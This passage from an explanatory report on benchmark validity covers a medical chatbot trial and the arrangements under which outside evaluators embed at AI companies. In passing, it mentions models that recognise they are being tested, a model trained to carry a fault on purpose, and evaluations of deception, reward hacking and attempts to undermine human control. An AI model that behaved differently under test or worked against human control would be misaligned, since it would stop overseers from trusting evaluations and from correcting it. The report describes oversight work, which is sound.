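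The study is a proof of concept, and the models it tested are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so its 28% may partly reflect poor elicitation, but leaving GPT-4 out raises the rank correlation only to about 0.1. The exam also lists possible answers while the notes do not, and every model's exam score fell when the researchers added more options. A doctor's recorded plan is also sometimes wrong. The researchers suggest that hospitals could run such comparisons on their own records and publish only the results, which would protect patients' privacy.

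A comparison can also help locate the cause of a gap. The healthcare paper that proposes BenchmarkCards reexamined a trial in which members of the public used a language model as a medical assistant. The model identified the right condition in 95% of cases when given a complete description written by doctors, but only 34% of the people using it did so.

The researchers changed one condition at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients wrote the description, and to 64% when they exchanged several messages with the model. The final drop, to 34%, is the difference between what the model concluded and what people concluded after using it. A more realistic benchmark could therefore have revealed at most 31 of the 61 points lost. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, attribute the other 30 to whether patients act on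 the model's advice, but they calculated that figure by subtraction, so it includes every other difference between the test and the trial. Changing the conditions in a different order could also have changed the figure for each step.

The size of the gap depends on the outcome measured. When the task was to decide what to do next, such as going to hospital or staying at home, accuracy fell only from 56% to 44%. The comparison also needs a control group, because the 95% and 34% figures don't show whether the model helped. In this trial, people with the model did no better than people without it.

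A convenient outcome can also mislead. In another study the paper describes, health workers preferred notes written with a model's help, but the model did not help them choose which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

Such trials are slow and expensive, so Raman and colleagues recommend starting with the cheaper steps. A team first compares the BenchmarkCard with its own plans and collects conversations with real users. It then measures how much each difference lowers performance and improves the model where the loss is large. Last, it runs an experiment on what people do with the answers.

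### Outside evaluators

Outside bodies can check a laboratory with blood samples of known HbA1c, but AI evaluators have no equivalent supply of models whose true tendencies are known. The closest substitute is a model that researchers have trained to have a fault, like those in Montoya and colleagues' study of unspoken test awareness. An outside evaluator could run a company's safety tests on such a model to see whether the tests detect the fault, although a fault that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

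In autumn 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst problems may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models. In addition, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

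Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Under the reported terms, Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

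OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the task closest to checking whether scores track their targets. Its staff will spend six weeks investigating how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read models' full written reasoning and many records of earlier tests.

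OpenAI has more control over Transluce's pilot than a laboratory has over its quality testing. It approves the staff, decides requests for further access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a safety test failed only on such a model, the public would not find out, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

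Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research can also explain publicly what limited its work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators, but his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

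Laboratories that measure HbA1c must meet fixed limits on error. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators embedded in a company should see or how they should report it. Two evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts on the same company because one saw more. But an embedded evaluator can ask what a score means, while a laboratory's quality testing shows only whether it has measured HbA1c correctly. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December 2026, so it is too early to say how well embedded evaluation works.

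### A template for stating when not to use a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps for anyone who draws a conclusion from a benchmark: state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. The template below adds lines for what nobody has checked and for uses to avoid. The example uses the model from the fresh-test calculation.

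| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion someone wants to draw | The model is better at problems of this kind than five older models |
| Score | 82% on 500 public questions, compared with an average of 75% |
| The conclusion follows only if | The model gained no advantage from the questions being public |
| Evidence for | None |
| Evidence against | Its lead disappears on 500 new questions; the excess drop is 7 points, with a standard error of about 3 |
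| Not checked | Grading errors; how much the drop varies between uncontaminated models; results with real users |
| Do not use the score to | Rank the model above the older ones or predict its accuracy on new problems |
| Use instead | The score of 70% on the new questions, for as long as they stay secret |
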